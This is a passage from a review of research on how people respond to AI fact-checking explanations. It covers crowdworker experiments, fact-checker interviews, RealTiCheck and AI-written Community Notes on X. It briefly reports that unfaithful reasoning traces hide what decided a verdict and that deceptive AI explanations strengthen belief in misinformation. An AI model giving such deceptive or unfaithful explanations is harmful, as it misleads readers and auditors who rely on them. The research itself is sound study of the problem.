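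An English trace can also hide a misunderstanding of the original text. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, found that reasoning in English usually gave more accurate answers. But on school-level maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, they attributed 30% of the wrong answers in high-resource languages and 77% in low-resource ones to translation errors that the model could have avoided by reasoning in the original language. In fact verification, such an error could produce a well-grounded explanation of a different claim, as described earlier, and an auditor who reads only English would have no reason to suspect it.

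## Experiments with readers and interviews with fact-checkers

A reader can catch a mistake in an explanation only by comparing it with something, such as the evidence or their own knowledge. Experiments differ a lot in what they provide for this comparison, which may be partly why their results conflict on whether explanations mislead.

### Explanations with the evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 crowdworkers to judge a fact-checking system's output. Each person assessed eight claims from DRUID, one of the datasets on which Sun and colleagues tested CLUE. The screen showed the claim, the system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened the evidence documents. Participants could use the system's prediction or choose to do more research. Half of the predictions were wrong.

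One group also got an ordinary explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the system's uncertainty made with CLUE, and the third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the certainty.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
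| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the system's predictions. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. People used wrong predictions four percentage points more often with a verdict explanation than with none, which could matter in a widely used tool.

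Explanations did make people much less likely to open all the evidence, so they depended more on the explanation to represent it accurately. This was fairly safe in the experiment because the researchers had lightly edited the explanations, evening out their length and structure and adding the quoted passages or the certainty figure where the model had left them out. Skipping the evidence is riskier when the explanations are unedited.

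The researchers also had every verdict explanation begin by stating which parts of the evidence had "the most impact" on the verdict. That is a claim about faithfulness, but the text that followed came from an ordinary prompt. The experiment didn't test whether those parts had influenced the model, and participants had no way to find out.

Some participants found the uncertainty explanations confusing. For the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy invested in building it, the system returned "false" with 31% certainty. It attributed part of its uncertainty to a match between "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim. Even if this accurately describes the model, it is hard to see what a reader could do with it. The verdict explanation was that a well-placed windmill can take three years or less to generate the energy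 used to build it.

People used 62.6% of the predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. They favored the high-certainty predictions even though certainty was unrelated to whether a verdict was correct in this experiment, which balanced right and wrong predictions across both levels.

Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources so that familiar outlets wouldn't sway participants, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about the missing names. Some tried to guess the kind of source from the language and layout, and some took statistics as a sign of a reputable source. If the names were visible, people might judge evidence by its publisher and read less of it.

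People who trusted the system more reported using its explanations more often and the evidence less often. They also used its predictions more, with an overall correlation of 0.43. But the paper reports a negative correlation between the two in each of the three groups. Groups this similar can't combine to give a clearly positive correlation, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

### When the explanation is convincing and wrong

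An earlier experiment found that wrong explanations did serious harm. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FM2, a game in which players write claims to fool each other. GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

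The table shows how often people judged claims correctly, split by whether GPT-3.5's explanation of the claim was right. Results for people who never saw the explanations are split the same way, because the split separates easier claims from harder ones.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Claim and ten passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
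| Claim and explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Claim and explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |
| Claim, passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People who read explanations took less time than people who read the passages and were about as accurate overall (74% against 73%). But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said an explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

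Whether explanations or passages lead to better judgements depends on how often the model is right. If $a$ is that share, the expected accuracies are

$$\text{explanation} = 0.87a + 0.35(1-a), \qquad \text{passages} = 0.79a + 0.54(1-a)$$

The two are equal at $a \approx 0.70$. If the model were right 95% of the time and people reacted to it in the same way, readers of explanations would reach about 84% and readers of passages about 78%. Explanations from a good model could therefore help on average but still mislead most readers when the model is wrong. Readers who have come to trust a 95% accurate system may also be less alert to its mistakes than these participants were.

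Si and colleagues use the term "contrastive explanation" for one that presents the case for both sides of a claim. These explanations raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right, because readers now had to choose a side themselves and GPT-3.5 could generate a convincing case for the wrong one. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in all-time wins. The supporting explanation attributed this ranking to Wikipedia, while the refuting one correctly placed him fifth, and some readers believed the supporting explanation.

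By the same calculation as above, contrastive explanations beat single ones only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. In both columns of the table, they did no better than the passages. Readers mostly chose the side that seemed stronger. In about a quarter of cases, both explanations gave the same answer even though the model had been told to argue for opposite sides, and readers accepted that answer.

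### Does easy access to evidence account for the difference?

Warren and colleagues suggest that their participants read critically because the evidence was easy to reach. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people clicked on the links only 10% to 28% of the time, and about 7% for some health questions. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The researchers also mention that the explanations referred directly to the evidence, and that fact-checking may have seemed more important than the question-answering tasks in earlier studies.

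Easy access is a good explanation for why people opened the documents, but it is less clear that access protected them from wrong explanations, because every group had it. Si and colleagues compared explanations with and without passages on the same screen. On wrongly explained claims, accuracy was 35% with the explanation alone, 43% with both, and 54% with the passages alone. The difference between 35% and 43% wasn't statistically significant. Participants who had both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so most probably read at least some of the passages. With 16 people per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, but it gives little support to the idea that access is enough to protect people from wrong explanations.

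The studies used different baselines, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Si and colleagues compared people who got a wrong verdict with reasons against people who got no verdict, so the drop from 49% to 35% combines the effects of the verdict and the reasons. In the later study, even the group without explanations got the verdict. Both results could be correct if a wrong verdict causes most of the harm and the reasons add little.

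The studies also gave participants different choices. Si and colleagues required an answer of "true" or "false", while Warren and colleagues let participants put off the decision by asking for more research. Warren and colleagues added this option after a pilot in which people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the system. The option makes it easy to reject a prediction, because participants don't have to work out the right answer. The amount of reading differed too, with two documents in one study and ten passages averaging 188 words in the other.

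A better test would vary the evidence (on the screen, behind a link or absent) separately from the explanation, and give every group the same verdict.

### Arguments that add no facts

Explanations can sway people even when they contain no evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers to common-sense questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the expected answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. The argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share bedrooms.

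Arguments for incorrect answers raised those answers' average rating by nearly half a point on both sets of questions. Arguments against correct answers lowered those answers' average rating by 1.39 points on one set and 1.08 on the other. Arguments for correct answers also lowered their average rating, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers take a defence of something obvious as a hint that it is in doubt.

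Some of this movement may be reasonable, because an argument can remind people of circumstances they hadn't considered. But no argument about how long bridges usually take to build should outweigh a sentence that dates the bridge's opening to May 1934. A reader without that sentence, however, is in much the same position as Palta and colleagues' participants. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

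Readers may accept different kinds of reasons from software than from people. In a Penn State experiment, 291 people in the United States saw headlines in simulated social media posts, with a fact-check credited either to an AI system or to human fact-checkers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* that participants trusted the two about equally overall. Participants trusted AI more to spot suspicious wording and people more to piece together evidence. They preferred either kind of explanation to none.

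This complicates the usual view of plausibility. A journalist who called a claim refuted because it ends in a year would sound absurd, but some readers might accept that reason for model B's "refuted" verdict if they expect a machine to rely on surface clues. The experiment measured trust, not whether readers would be right to accept either kind of reason.

### Lay readers and journalists

Professional training seems to reduce both the benefits and the risks of explanations. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists rate eight news items before and after seeing a system's rating. One version of the system gave only the rating, another added highlights and a readability score, and the third added a free-text explanation. The system's rating was wrong for two of the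 eight items.

With the system's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while the journalists' barely changed, from 88% to 89%. Crowdworkers did best with free-text explanations, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that these brought them close to expert level. Their evidence is that the two groups no longer differed significantly in that condition, but it included only ten journalists, so a sizeable difference could have gone undetected.

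Explanations also increased the crowdworkers' trust in the system. Both groups followed its ratings less often on the two items it got wrong, but the crowdworkers still followed them more often than the journalists did. Schmitt and colleagues warn that free-text explanations can lead lay readers to trust a system blindly.

The system didn't exist. The researchers assigned the ratings and took the explanations from human-written material, including the summaries on fact-checking websites. The explanations made people trust the supposed system more, even though there was no model whose reasoning they could reflect.

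### What readers can notice

Readers do catch some faults. Si and colleagues asked participants how they had reached their decisions. Among those who saw only explanations and judged correctly despite a wrong one, 40.7% said they had noticed that it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and has his grave in New York, then confirmed both details. When participants also had the passages, 63.5% of such correct judgements came from reading them. Warren and colleagues' participants also noticed when an explanation didn't match the evidence.

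These are failures of consistency and grounding, which readers can see in the text, whereas unfaithfulness usually isn't visible there. Models A and B can give the same explanation, so readers would respond to both in the same way. One of Warren and colleagues' participants reported considering whether the system's decision "was based off the evidence". But people can check only whether the decision agrees with the evidence, and model B's decision would agree with it.

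How much people rely on a system doesn't measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation can reduce reliance. A faithful explanation of model B would reveal its shortcut and should make people stop using the model's verdicts, while an unfaithful one could keep their trust.

Readers' behaviour would be more informative about faithfulness if they had to predict the model's verdict on changed evidence. For example, after reading model B's explanation about the bridge, most people would expect a different verdict if the evidence gave the opening as May 1932. The verdict would stay the same, which would show that the explanation was unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* ran this kind of test with language models instead of human readers. Neither Si and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues asked people to make such predictions.

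### What ten fact-checkers asked for

Professionals want more from an explanation than a reason to accept the verdict. For their 2025 study, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from Europe, Africa, Asia, North America and South America, with two to twelve years of fact-checking experience. Each described how they had handled a recent claim, which tools they had used and how they explained their decisions.

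Fact-checkers work hard to find and weigh sources. They typically consult several primary sources, such as government reports and official statistics, and interview experts (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026, *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*). An explanation that "reports confirm" the bridge's opening date is of little use to them, because they need to know which report and where its author got the date.

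The table sorts the interviewees' demands, some of them mentioned earlier, by the property each one involves:

| Demand | Property | What it means for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the model's reasoning | Faithfulness | Comparing 1932 with May 1934 has to be what produced "refuted" |
| Refer to specific evidence | Grounding | Sentence 2 has to give the date that the explanation attributes to it |
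| State how certain the model is | Faithfulness | If the explanation blames low certainty on a vague source, clearing up the vagueness should raise it |
| Point out conflicting or missing evidence | Grounding | "No source mentions an earlier opening" has to match what the search found |
| Make the check repeatable | Grounding | Someone else has to be able to find sentence 2 and reach the same verdict |

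Faithfulness can also matter when an explanation refers to evidence. "The verdict is based on sentence 2" is a claim about the model, so checking it requires a deletion test, unlike "Sentence 2 says May 1934", which is a claim about the source.

Plausibility isn't in the table, but it affects whether a fact-checker notices an unmet demand. A fluent text can appear to meet all five demands while listing steps the model didn't take and inventing a reason for its level of certainty. A fact-checker can verify the demands that concern grounding by looking up the sources. To verify the two that concern faithfulness, they would have to rerun the model on altered input or rely on someone who has.

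The interviews took place in June and July 2024, before reasoning models were common. Many systems now produce a reasoning trace by default, which resembles what the fact-checkers asked for, but the tests with planted hints showed that a trace can leave out what determined the answer.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Warren and colleagues recruited through professional mailing lists, social media and a fact-checking conference, and three of the ten people worked in Poland. What people say they want in an interview may also differ from what helps them under a deadline. For example, the journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' study found explanations useful but were no more accurate with them.

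### Claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues compared the verdicts of their system, RealTiCheck, with those of seven professional fact-checkers. Over six days, the professionals checked 174 claims of the kind they face every day, all less than 24 hours old. RealTiCheck searched the web for news about each claim and used language models to judge whether the news supported it.

RealTiCheck's F1 score on the "supported" label was 0.87 for claims on which the fact-checkers all agreed. When the system required at least 75% of the evidence to support a claim before accepting it, 88% of its "supported" verdicts were correct. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between wrongly accepting claims and missing true ones, with an F1 score of 0.83.

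The trial compared verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the fact-checkers would have found an explanation useful or noticed a misleading one. A faithful explanation of this system would have to mention which threshold it used. If four out of ten articles supported a claim, RealTiCheck would accept it with the lower threshold but not with the higher one. An explanation that quoted the articles accurately but didn't mention the threshold would be well grounded but leave out what decided the verdict.

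An earlier trial, which Warren and colleagues cite, asked journalists about a fact-verification tool's evidence as well as its verdicts. The journalists reported that the tool classified only 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant.

### AI-written notes on X

The largest body of evidence on explanations in everyday use comes from Community Notes on X. Contributors propose short, sourced notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have been able to submit notes written by AI, and raters see a label identifying them as AI-written.

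Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI system run by the Community Notes team. In June 2026, the system wrote 52% of the notes that X showed widely. Of the posts with such a note, 42% had only AI-written notes. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any.

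Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X for three months. The AI writer used one of X's Grok models to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write it. They used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 of the AI writer's notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts.

Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and faster on the right. Yet X showed 13% of the AI notes widely, compared with 18% of the human ones. This is partly because AI writers have to wait until enough users have flagged a post, so their notes arrive later. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every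 note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

Raters can also give reasons for their ratings. The table shows how often they chose some of these reasons, averaged over posts that had both kinds of note. The first row comes from favourable or mixed ratings, and the others come from unfavourable or mixed ones.

| Reason | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
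| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The AI writer's advantage was in its sources and tone. Raters called its notes incorrect about as often as human ones, and the small difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of the unnecessary notes corrected jokes or opinions that the model had taken literally. Raters chose which notes to rate and knew which ones came from AI, so the label may have influenced them in either direction.

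These ratings measure how plausible the notes are to an unusually demanding audience. They also partly measure grounding, since the links let people check the sources. They can't measure faithfulness, because raters learn nothing about how the model came to consider a post misleading. A model could judge a post misleading because of its author's style and still write a note with good sources.

Miller and colleagues' system also selects notes that people are likely to approve of. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained further on Community Notes data, each draft up to three notes on a post. A classifier trained on past ratings then picks the draft from each version that people are most likely to find helpful. Other models filter out weak drafts, and another monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. The filters also check sourcing, but if two drafts are both well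 sourced, the system will choose the one with more appeal.

Whether a post gets a note also depends on factors the note doesn't mention. Before drafting begins, a model estimates how likely the post is to get a helpful note, from signals such as its content, its likes and reposts, and the author's history. A reader who sees a note on one post but not on a similar one could easily conclude that only the first was misleading, when the second may have had too few views.

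In X's separate Collaborative Notes feature, the text of a note keeps changing after publication. As *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes, AI drafts a note when an experienced contributor flags a post. Other contributors rate the draft and suggest changes, and the system can replace it with a new version. The revisions may correct errors or add better sources, but they also make the final note a poorer record of why the model wrote its first draft, because part of the text reflects what the raters wanted it to say.
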